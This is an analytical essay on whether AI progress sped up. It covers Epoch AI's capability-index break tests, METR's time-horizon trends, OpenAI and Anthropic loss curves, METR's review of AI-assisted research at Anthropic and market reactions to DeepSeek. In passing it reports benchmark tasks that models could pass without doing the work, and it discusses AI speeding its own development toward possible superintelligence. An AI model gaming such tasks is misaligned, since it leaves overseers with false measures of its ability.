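On WeirdML, a single straight line forecast best. Epoch AI suggests this may be because WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. But the result is only weak evidence that progress in some skills did not speed up, because the WeirdML record has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change of pace would be hard to detect. WeirdML scores also rise slowly with capability. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a model has to gain about 35 points on the ECI to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, compared with about 13 on ARC-AGI, so the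 same error in a score distorts the capability estimate almost three times as much on WeirdML.

### The bend of April 2024

An earlier Epoch AI analysis used a more conventional break test. It covered 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025, of which 17 set a new record on the ECI. Epoch AI fitted two straight lines that met at a break, tried 5,000 possible dates for the break, and kept the one with the smallest squared errors, April 8, 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year afterwards.

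Epoch AI compared the bent line with a single straight line using two standard criteria, AIC and BIC, which penalise a model for each number it fits. The odds favour the bend by 13.5 to 1 under AIC and 5.7 to 1 under BIC. These odds probably overstate the evidence for the bend, because both criteria count the break date as one ordinary coefficient, and searching thousands of dates gives the model more freedom to fit noise than one such coefficient would.

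Epoch AI also resampled the 17 data points 2,000 times. The model with a bend scored better on AIC in 90% of the samples and on BIC in about 80%. A similar exercise gave 90% intervals of 1.3 to 3.1 for the speed-up and March 2023 to August 2024 for its date.

The intervals are wide partly because the early record is thin. Only six of the 17 record-setting models came out before the break, and only two of those, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, in the two years before it. GPT-4's score of 126 has an interval of 115 to 133, but the fit gave it the same weight as Gemini 3 Pro's score, which has an interval less than half as wide. Epoch AI now calculates the index with a Bayesian model. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) reports that this gives better-justified uncertainty estimates. A break test that used those estimates could give less weight to poorly measured models.

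### How METR's doubling time got shorter

Epoch AI also found a break in METR's data in October 2024, when progress accelerated by 40%. METR had first estimated, in March 2025, that time horizons had doubled steadily about every seven months since 2019. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR expanded its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and compared the trends.

| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
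|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

(The top figure in the last column uses old estimates for the models before 2023, which METR did not retest.) The doubling time gets shorter with each later starting year on both sets of tasks, whereas steady growth would give about the same doubling time from any starting year. Greenblatt found a milder speedup in August 2025, putting the doubling time at around 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

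With mostly the same models, measured progress since 2023 was 26% faster on the new tasks than on the old ones. METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. That 26% difference is more than half the size of the break Epoch AI found in the older data, so a reasonable change in the choice of tasks could hide much of a break like that or exaggerate it.

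METR was also running out of hard tasks. Most of the tasks behind the original measure took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 reached a time horizon of about 12 hours that month, but with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval spans 3.6 doublings, or about 16 months of progress at one doubling every 131 days.

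By June, METR (2026) could not set an upper limit on Claude Mythos 5's abilities, even with 38 of its hardest software tasks. It judged the model roughly on trend, partly because of information from Anthropic. A benchmark that cannot set an upper limit on a model's abilities could easily fail to show a change of pace.

For their November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues therefore used much longer tasks, along with some that are harder to score, and estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months. That is roughly half the original seven months, but at about 110 days it falls between METR's January estimates for models since 2023 and since 2024. The comparison is loose because the tasks differ. The new figure still confirms that progress is faster than the old trend, but it doesn't show that progress sped up again during 2026.

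### Could the acceleration be an artefact?

METR often has to guess how long people need for a task. It had timed people successfully on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its January set. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for this uncertainty and for people's failed attempts. A systematic error in the human times could move the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This is because doubling every task's human time would double every model's horizon and leave the slope on a logarithmic chart unchanged.

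An error that grows with task difficulty would change the slope. For example, if METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, those tasks would look shorter than they are. METR would then underestimate recent models' horizons, and real progress would be faster than it reports. ErnestScribbler could not test for this and has asked METR for the data.

The time humans need for a task may also be an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI models on METR's 228 tasks. METR's usual method assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the relationship from the data and found that difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes. A tenfold increase from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier for a model than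 one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

This could have distorted the record in the period of the suspected break, because the best models crossed that range between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and the end of 2024. But Nguyen and Fithian also plotted each model's estimated ability without converting it back into human time. After rescaling, the result was almost identical to METR's curve, with an R² of 0.996, so the uneven scale is unlikely to have created the bend. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth.

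The ECI's units are arbitrary, but multiplying the whole scale by ten would multiply both slopes by ten and leave their ratio at 1.85. Stretching only the top of the scale, however, would make steady progress look like acceleration. Epoch AI's method treats a point as a fixed change in the log-odds of a model's expected score on a given benchmark. It doesn't use release dates, so it has no built-in tendency to produce a bend in 2024. But treating equal changes in log-odds as equal gains in ability is a convention that benchmark data can't confirm or refute.

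Saturated benchmarks make the ECI less precise. Most benchmarks become too easy within one to three years, according to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, so the index joins old benchmarks to new ones. The index includes a model only if the model has at least four scores between 10% and 90%. *A benchmark is a sensor* uses a simplified version of the index to show why scores near 0% or 100% are less informative. A score of 50% on the hardest part of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, puts a model at 161.6 on the index, give or take 0.75. A score of 95% puts it at 176, give or take 4.

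Neither of Epoch AI's tests corrects for questions that leaked into training data. This is a concern because leaks had a large effect on the rate of price decline in Zhu's study. But leaks would create a false acceleration only if they inflated recent scores by growing amounts. METR has dealt with a related problem, tasks that a model can score well on without doing the work. Its January revision removed 15 tasks and changed 53, often because they were confusing, badly scored or easy to cheat on.

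Developers might also publish only their best results. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, scores on a set of older benchmarks come from developers' own reports. If developers chose flattering scores, older models would probably look too good and later progress too slow, which is the opposite of the pattern in the data.

More frequent releases can make progress look faster, because the best of many noisy scores tends to be higher than the best of a few. If each model's score has a random error of about 2 points, the highest score among three equally good models will be about 1.7 points too high on average, and the highest among ten about 3.1 points too high. Going from three releases to ten would raise the record by 1.4 points, or about five weeks of progress at 14 points a year. This increase is far too small to explain a near-doubling of the pace.

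Periods with frequent releases also get more weight in the statistics. Epoch AI's April study dealt with this by preparing the data in four ways. One used only the main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, leaving out minor variants. Another drew a straight line between successive records and gave every day equal weight. All four led to the same broad conclusions.

### Faster at what?

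The hardest objection to answer is that these measures cover a narrow range of skills. The three on which Epoch AI found acceleration consist largely of programming and mathematics. Companies have targeted these subjects, which are well suited to reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI accepts that progress may not have sped up as much in other areas.

METR's November update included tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show that models are weaker at such work, but not how fast they are improving at it. Kinniment and colleagues found that models are improving on hard-to-score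 tasks too. Without a long record of results on such tasks, nobody can test whether that improvement sped up in 2024.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For the length of task that models complete 80% of the time, estimates based on the ECI and METR's record were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. A constant ratio would not affect the growth rate, but Naam finds that OpenAI's internal figure also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than an extrapolation of METR's trend would predict. Four months of data from one company can't show what happened across the industry in 2024, but they are a good reason not to assume that progress on real work sped up as much as progress on benchmarks.

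### The date and the cause

Epoch AI's best estimate of when the pace changed is April 8, 2024, five months before OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model. Even the latest date in the 90% interval, August 19, is more than three weeks before the release.

This may be because Epoch AI required the two fitted lines to meet at the break, so its test could not represent a sudden jump. Suppose the first reasoning models raised the record by 3 points in September 2024 and progress then continued 7.1 points a year faster than before. If you extend the new line backwards, it meets the old one 3 / 7.1 = 0.42 years earlier, in April 2024. The April study allowed a jump and found one.

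But the record also rose quickly before any reasoning model came out. It gained less than 1 point between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, then nearly 6 points by late May, when Google released Gemini 1.5 Pro. The intervals for these scores are up to 18 points wide, so the faster rise could be noise, or something other than reasoning models could have already started to speed up progress.

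The break test may also have assigned a break date to a smooth upward curve, because Epoch AI compared the bend only with a straight line. The April 2026 study included smooth curves and did not rule out some of them.

Epoch AI warns that the "reasoning split" is not a clean division, although its name suggests a cause. Within the same few months, developers used more reinforcement learning, models began to write out their reasoning, and companies let them use more compute to answer each question. Because the same models included these changes, a line drawn through their scores measures the combined effect of all three. To separate the effects, researchers would need to compare versions of one model that differ in only one of these respects.

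## Investigations of the 2026 acceleration at OpenAI and Anthropic

AI companies have data that public records lack, such as the pretraining loss of each base model and the compute used in each stage of training. In November 2026 OpenAI published some of its loss figures, and METR reported on eleven weeks of work inside Anthropic. Both sets of data show faster progress in 2026. People disagree about what caused it, and therefore about whether it will last.

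### What OpenAI's loss record shows

Cotra and Denain fitted their two straight lines to the losses of 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5, all measured on OpenAI's own code. The fit has four free parameters: a starting level, two slopes and the date when the lines meet. That date was February 2026, when the yearly decrease in loss went from 0.022 to 0.156.

Loss is a logarithm, so these slopes convert to percentage growth rates. The typical probability that a model gave to the correct token rose by about 2% a year before the hinge and 17% a year after it. Cotra and Denain left an unreleased internal model out of the fit. Its loss is lower than that of any released model, so loss was still falling when OpenAI published the figures.

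The slow early trend, a fall in loss of 0.022 a year, averages over very uneven progress. Loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which would take more than three and a half years at that rate, then barely changed until GPT-5.2. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to November 2026, loss fell from 0.91 to a little under 0.8, or roughly 0.03 a year. That is not far above the early rate, so the record could show a long stall and a recovery rather than a new trend.

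Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4.5 has about the same loss as the later GPT-5.5. GPT-4.5 was a very large model, and OpenAI then went back to smaller models with higher losses. Part of the fall in loss in 2026 therefore only returned OpenAI to a level it had already reached.

The philosopher Toby Ord also worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI admits that its test set is small. Mowshowitz thinks an artefact is possible but unlikely. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens, which could have hidden some early progress. If the new tokens were 5% longer on average, a model that predicted each character equally well would have a 5% higher loss per token, about 0.96 instead of 0.91. That would cancel two years of improvement at the early slope. It would not explain the steep fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed its tokens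 again.

Testing only on code is a more serious limitation. Raschka suggests that some future gains in pretraining will come from deciding how much code to include in the training data. If a company included more code, its models' loss on code would probably fall faster than their loss on other text.

### Two years of work arriving at once

*gw's Shortform* (2026), by a forum user, offers a simple explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and could then apply a backlog of ordinary improvements together with computing power it had not managed to use for pretraining. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at the same time.

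By gw's estimate, five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra. Outsiders think the largest training runs take three or four months, which leaves time for a few scale-ups, possibly overlapping. gw does not claim to know that this happened, but calls it "the null hypothesis to beat" and criticises METR for leaving it out of its analysis.

A rough calculation shows whether such a backlog could be big enough. If compute normally grows 5× a year and efficiency 3×, two missed years are worth 15², or 225 times as much effective compute. Under a scaling law with floor *E* and exponent *a*, cutting the loss from 0.9 to 0.8 takes

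[(0.9 − *E*) / (0.8 − *E*)]^(1/*a*)

times as much. With *a* = 0.05 and a floor of 0.4, the answer is 87 times, well within the backlog. With a floor of 0.6 it is about 3,300 times, so a backlog of 225 would explain only part of the fall. These values of *a* and *E* are illustrative, and the result is very sensitive to them.

Raschka would like to see OpenAI's chart with training compute on the horizontal axis instead of dates. If all the models lay on one smooth curve, larger training runs would explain the fall. If the 2026 models lay below the curve, better methods or data must have contributed. Even then, people would need to know when OpenAI's researchers developed the methods, because a backlog of old ideas and a burst of new ones would look the same on the chart.

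The explanations make different predictions for 2027. Suppose the best loss is 0.80 at the end of 2026. If OpenAI has used up its backlog, loss should fall to about 0.77 or 0.78 by the end of 2027, depending on whether progress returns to the long-run average or the early slope. If the new slope lasts, loss should fall to 0.64. The gap between these predictions is larger than the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, so a few new models should be enough to tell the explanations apart.

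The new slope can't last long. At 0.156 a year, loss would reach zero in about five years, which would require a model to predict every token with certainty. Under a scaling law, loss also falls more and more slowly when compute grows steadily. Staying on the line through 2027 would therefore take faster growth in compute, or faster improvement in methods and data. According to Lorica, Pachocki thinks a burst of advances in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to the discoveries.

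### Why capability indexes did not bend with the loss

If better pretraining made models much more capable, other measures should have accelerated at the same time. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's finding that OpenAI's loss broke its trend but the ECI and METR's own capability index did not. In a note on December 5, 2026, METR proposed that models differ in how well they use extra output tokens. Loss scores a single prediction, whereas capability tests usually let a model write out its reasoning before answering. A model could be much better at prediction but gain less from reasoning at length, leaving its overall capability near the old trend. METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a type of note that it reviews less thoroughly than its usual reports.

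Later training can greatly affect capability. GPT-4o and o3 had nearly equal losses, but the gap in capability between them equaled more than a year and a half of progress at 14 points a year.

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, published the company's loss curve beside OpenAI's. Loss falls over time in both. A second company's record is useful because delays at OpenAI should not affect Anthropic's curve, while a cause common to both companies, such as help from AI, should make loss fall faster in both. Only the shapes of the curves can be compared, since the companies train on different data and split text differently.

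Kaplan was replying to Pachocki, who had proposed that each company set limits on loss and cross each one only when it can understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool, but objects that a limit on it would not cover reinforcement learning. Companies might respond by putting more effort into that stage, or use the waiting time to find better training methods. The limit could then cause loss to level off while models kept becoming more capable.

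### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's investigation of Anthropic covered the later stages of training as well. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models.

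The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which includes the company's unreleased models. METR found that the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic therefore made as much progress in about one year as it would have made in almost two years at the earlier rate.

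That interval allows for noise in the data but not for every choice METR could have made in the analysis. Other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave an estimate of 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies. Overall, METR judges the speed-up on well-specified tasks to be a factor of around 2, and would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

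This result depends heavily on the internal models. Mowshowitz (2026) says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos, with progress otherwise continuing at the old pace. The internal models make that explanation hard to believe. Adding the newest internal models also raised the estimate to 1.9, from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic document.

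Part of the acceleration may still have been a one-time jump. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart without the mid-sized Sonnet models. The remaining data fitted well with a jump at Mythos, the first of a larger family of models, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before. In this case, a jump and a change in slope probably both happened.

Anthropic's published estimate was slightly lower. In August it said that AI had sped up its research considerably, but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the same report, which gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than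 the uncertainty in either number, so whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold depended mostly on how it described the estimate. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the models of July 15 may plausibly have crossed the company's early-warning threshold, but agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

### Ruling out training compute

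*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. Steady growth in compute produces steady progress, so compute would have to grow faster than before to explain an acceleration, and public figures suggest that it did not.

Suppose training compute grows 5× a year and supplies half of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale, with better methods and data supplying the rest. If methods and data kept contributing at the same rate, doubling the overall pace would require compute's contribution to triple, which means compute would have to grow by 5³, or 125 times, in a year. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* finds nothing close to that. A company can briefly train a much larger model by moving chips from other work, which may explain a jump at Mythos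 but not a year of faster progress.

### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It thinks other factors probably influenced the speed-up in late 2025. If so, AI became a major driver only after the faster pace had begun.

The 80% is an informed judgement by people with unusual access rather than a measurement, and outsiders can't check the reasoning behind it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic described these redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where they depended on hidden evidence. It also notes that much of this evidence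 had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates how much AI would have to help researchers to double the overall pace. Researchers improve methods, which are only one part of effective compute. If methods normally supply a share *s* of its growth and compute keeps growing as before, methods must improve 1 + 1/*s* times as fast to double the overall pace. For *s* between a half and two-thirds, this means 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra widens the range to 2–3 times because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

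Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experimental compute matter equally:

rate of improvement in methods = constant × labour^0.5 × research compute^0.5.

If research compute follows its earlier trend, improving methods 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times as much effective labour. She raises the figure to perhaps 10, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner and each new improvement takes more work. Anthropic's staff informally report that internal models multiply their work by about 12.

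The agreement between 10 and 12 is less impressive than it looks because it depends on the figure used for the overall speed-up. If that figure were 1.4, as in METR's estimate with all developers, the same formula would give a labour multiplier of only 2.6 to 3.2, before any allowance for harder ideas. Other measures can also overstate productivity gains. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that engineers contributed 8 times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026, but says that this is almost certainly more than the true gain in productivity.

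### The case for research compute

Cotra's calculation holds research compute to its old path. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that Anthropic had a strong reason to raise it. If AI lets researchers produce *K* times as many ideas and write the code to test them, those ideas are worth little unless the company can run more experiments. He uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, close to Cotra's:

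software progress = constant × labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

If AI multiplies effective labour by *K* and the company also multiplies research compute by *K*, progress becomes *K*^0.55 × *K*^0.45 = *K* times as fast. On a logarithmic scale, AI's work accounts for 55% of this speedup and the extra compute for 45%. Splitting the 80% that METR attributes to AI in the same proportions gives 44% to AI itself and 36% to research compute, with the remaining 20% unexplained.

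METR ruled out compute for training models but not compute for experiments, so its finding does not refute this. Some of METR's interviews support Tadepalli. One researcher said people can now "spam 10 ideas" and see what works. Another said the bottleneck was no longer code but ideas and compute.

The result depends on how fully Anthropic increased its research compute. If it multiplied research compute by *K*^*x* instead of *K*, AI's share of the combined effect is

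0.55 / (0.55 + 0.45 · *x*).

This is 55% when *x* = 1 and 100% when *x* = 0. It reaches 80% when *x* is about 0.31, so Anthropic would have made less than a third of the full adjustment on a logarithmic scale. Tadepalli finds that unlikely after a year, because how to divide up compute is one of the most important decisions such a company makes.

His calculation assumes that the cost of each extra chip stays the same, which he concedes is probably false. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026) reports that AI's share reaches 80% only if the cost of additional compute rises about 2.5-fold each time its use doubles. If labour and compute are harder to substitute for each other than the formula assumes, the share stays below 75% even if the cost rises fourfold. Giving labour a much larger exponent would also raise AI's share, but staff cost less than research compute, which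 suggests that labour's exponent should be lower than 0.55.

Costs probably did rise steeply. Anthropic's total spending on compute was already growing about 4× a year, so growth at that rate is part of the earlier trend. To get three times as much research compute as it would otherwise have had, Anthropic would have needed to speed up its purchases or take chips from training and customers. If even a third of its compute normally went to experiments, tripling that amount would use all of it. AI's share is therefore probably above Tadepalli's 44%, but his argument is a good reason to doubt that it is as high as 80%.

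Some of the disagreement is about how to assign credit. Tadepalli thinks METR may have counted the benefit of extra research compute as part of AI's contribution, because the compute became useful only once AI could supply more ideas. Much of that benefit would disappear without AI assistance, but progress would also slow if research compute stopped growing, so Tadepalli concludes that limits on research compute would work better than METR's figure implies.

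### Did Anthropic repeat OpenAI's speed-up?

A more basic objection is that AI assistance may not have caused the change. nostalgebraist separates the public ECI scores by company and finds that the industry-wide break of 2024 came from an acceleration at OpenAI. Anthropic's models showed no acceleration that year, but their rate of improvement roughly doubled in late 2025, as OpenAI's had earlier.

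OpenAI's progress sped up when it introduced reasoning models, and nobody credited coding agents, which were not yet good enough. nostalgebraist therefore suggests that Anthropic's speed-up may have the same cause, large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which arrived at Anthropic about a year later. Each company sped up once, by about the same factor. If the industry had instead gone through two accelerations, each doubling its pace, the best models would now be improving 4 times as fast as before 2024.

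Adding companies' figures together can produce an acceleration when none of the companies has sped up. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives an example from revenue. OpenAI's revenue was growing 3–4× a year and Anthropic's about 10×. As Anthropic became a larger part of the total, combined growth rose from 3.2× in 2024 to 4.7× in 2025 and an annualised 8× in 2026.

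nostalgebraist's explanation fits METR's view that factors other than AI affected late 2025. It is harder to reconcile with METR's judgement that AI now causes most of the acceleration, though the evidence for that judgement is hidden. The timing is not a perfect fit either. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet could already reason at length in February 2025, about eight months before the start of METR's faster period. The delay would have to come from how long Anthropic took to expand this kind of training, rather than from when it began.

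### Whether the faster pace will last

Cotra expects the acceleration to last and probably to grow. In her view, faster progress uses up ideas faster while the human workforce still grows at about its old rate, so help from AI must already be increasing just to keep the pace steady. Better models would speed up research further, which would produce better models sooner. If this compounds, she writes, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a year.

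METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Cotra's argument also depends on AI having caused the speed-up. If nostalgebraist is right, a change in training raised the pace at OpenAI and kept it high for more than a year without much help from coding agents. The same could then happen at Anthropic, where progress would stay fast but not keep accelerating.

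The recent trend on AECI is about 29 points a year, according to dprkay. Dividing that by 1.9 gives an earlier rate of about 15 points a year. The table shows what several possible paths would mean for 2027.

| Path after 2026 | Points gained in 2027 |
|---|---|
| One-off jump, then the old rate | 15 |
| Jump at Mythos and a slope 1.63 times the old one | 25 |
| Lasting slope 1.9 times the old one | 29 |
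| Pace doubles again during the year | 42 |

Results from a year of new models could rule out the first or last row. The middle rows differ by only 4 points, which is within the uncertainty for a single model on Epoch AI's version of the index. A gain of 29 points would also not identify the cause, since it fits both steady help from AI and a lasting change in training.

To find the cause, outsiders need to know what changed inside the companies. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes to report how much research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. Outsiders could use the compute figures to test Tadepalli's argument directly if the figures went back to before October 2025 and separated experiments from the training of new models. Anthropic also plans to give evaluators from several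 outside organisations access comparable to what its own risk assessment teams have.

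## How short-term events are measured and forecast

Confirming a change of pace from capability records may take a year of new models. Share prices respond to news within hours, so economists often use them to measure the effect of a single event. But these price movements measure a change in expected profits, which may have little to do with the technology itself.

### Event studies

An *event study* compares a share's return around an event with the return that would have been normal without it. MacKinlay (1997), in *Event Studies in Economics and Finance*, sets out the standard method. The researcher takes a period before the event, such as 120 or 250 trading days, and fits

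*R*(*t*) = *α* + *β* · *M*(*t*) + *e*(*t*),

where *R* is the share's daily return, *M* is the return of the whole market, *β* is how strongly the share moves with the market, *α* is its average return when the market is flat, and *e* is noise. The *abnormal return* on the day of the event is then

*AR* = *R* − (*α* + *β* · *M*).

To test whether an abnormal return is more than noise, the researcher divides it by the standard deviation of the noise. A ratio above about 2 or below about −2 would occur by chance on roughly one day in 20. If prices take several days to reflect the news, the researcher adds up the abnormal returns over those days, but the noise adds up too, so longer windows make small effects harder to detect.

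MacKinlay's example uses 600 quarterly earnings announcements by 30 large US companies. In the 189 cases where earnings beat analysts' forecasts by more than 2.5%, the average abnormal return that day was 0.97%, with a standard error of 0.104 percentage points. Together, these cases are very strong evidence of an effect. But the standard error implies noise of about 1.4% for a single announcement (0.104 × √189), so a 0.97% abnormal return for one company would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. MacKinlay warns that a test on one event is unlikely to be useful, and news about AI often involves only one event.

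### Nvidia's fall in January 2025

DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model built on it, on January 20, 2025. On January 27, Nvidia's shares fell 17.0% and the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, fell 1.5%. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, reports these as raw returns and does not claim that DeepSeek caused all of the fall.

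If Nvidia's *β* was 2 and its *α* close to zero, the market's fall explains roughly 3 percentage points of the stock's fall, which leaves an abnormal return of about −14%. With daily noise of 3%, that is almost five standard deviations, so this single event was large enough to stand out from the noise.

The adjustment removes too much because Nvidia was itself 6% or 7% of the S&P 500, and its fall accounted for more than 1 of the 1.5 percentage points the index lost. Most US shares rose that day, according to the Milwaukee Independent. Measured against the rest of the market, Nvidia's abnormal return was closer to −16%.

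Timing is a bigger problem. Event studies assume that prices react to news at once, but this price drop came a week after R1 and about a month after V3. Public attention also came late. *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026) dates its peak to January 27, by which time DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT at the top of Apple's US App Store. Investors may have needed a week to understand R1, or they may have sold because they expected everyone else to, and the price would be the same in either case.

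A preliminary paper by Zhao (2025), *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value*, used a longer window, from January 21 to 28. Companies that supply AI models or hardware had an average abnormal return of −4.6%. Companies whose managers had often discussed generative AI on earnings calls gained 1.2% relative to other companies, and the gain did not reverse over the next month. Investors seem to have expected DeepSeek to shift profits from companies that sell AI to companies that use it.

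### Was DeepSeek ahead of the cost trend?

Chip shares fell because DeepSeek's reported costs suggested that AI would need fewer chips. The company put the cost of training its V3 model at about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments.

Within days, Dario Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that V3's low training cost did not break the trend. He guessed that the cost of training a model to a given level falls by a factor of about 4 each year. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to twelve months before he wrote, so an equally good model should by then have cost three or four times less. He judged V3 to be enough worse than Sonnet to explain another factor of 2, so a cost up to 8 times lower would fit the trend. He wrote that Sonnet cost "a few $10M's". V3 was about 5 times cheaper if that means $30 million, and 8 times cheaper if it means $45 million.

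Amodei runs a competitor of DeepSeek, he did not publish Sonnet's exact cost, and the 4× is his guess. If we use Ho and colleagues' estimate of 2.7× a year instead, the expected saving would be four- to fivefold, and V3 would be on the trend or slightly ahead of it, so his conclusion still holds fairly well.

It depends more on which model V3 is compared with. Stanford's AI Index, which Taboga cites, puts the training cost of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B at $170 million, 30 times V3's, and Meta had released that model only five months before V3. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes a similar comparison and concludes that DeepSeek broke with the past by cutting the cost of a training run from over $100 million to a few million. But the gap between V3 and an expensive model reflects the other developer's inefficiency as well as DeepSeek's ingenuity. Mertens and colleagues,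 who compared many companies, found that DeepSeek used compute only 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers did, which supports Amodei.

DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens for R1, while OpenAI charged $60, about 27 times as much, for o1-preview, released four months earlier. Even at the steepest rate of decline that Roodman and Bye measured, 75× a year just after a model first reaches a score, prices would fall less than fivefold in four months. So R1 probably was a shock to the price of reasoning models. Much of the difference may have come from lower profit margins, though. Anyone could download R1 and run it, which kept its price near the cost of renting chips, and OpenAI had faced little competition of that kind before.

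### What chip demand did next

There was no lasting fall in demand for chips after the crash, though investors may have feared one. Nvidia (2025) had data-centre revenue of $35.6 billion in the quarter that ended the day before the crash, up 93% from a year earlier. In the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, it took in $107.6 billion, up 110% from a year earlier.

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had predicted something like this on the day of the fall. Crossing Wall Street's *CWS Market Review* (2025) quotes his post about the *Jevons paradox*, in which more efficient use of a resource raises total consumption of it. For total consumption of chips to rise, use has to grow by more than efficiency does. If a task needs a tenth of the computing it used to, people have to run more than ten times as many tasks. Taboga estimates that weekly traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace for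 AI models, grew about 109-fold, from 0.53 trillion tokens in January 2025 to 58 trillion in July 2026. OpenRouter carries only around 2% of the world's AI tokens and was gaining customers, so its growth is a poor measure of the worldwide increase.

Amodei called the drop in Nvidia's shares "baffling". Nvidia's later revenue doesn't quite prove him right, because if investors were wrong, they were wrong about how much difference DeepSeek would make. Reasoning models and agents use far more tokens per task, so companies might have bought as many chips or more even if R1 had never appeared.

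### What a price can reveal

A share price reflects expected future profits, discounted for time and risk. Nvidia's shares would fall if investors expected AI training to need fewer chips, expected new competitors or tighter export rules, or became more nervous, and the size of the fall wouldn't show which of these caused it.

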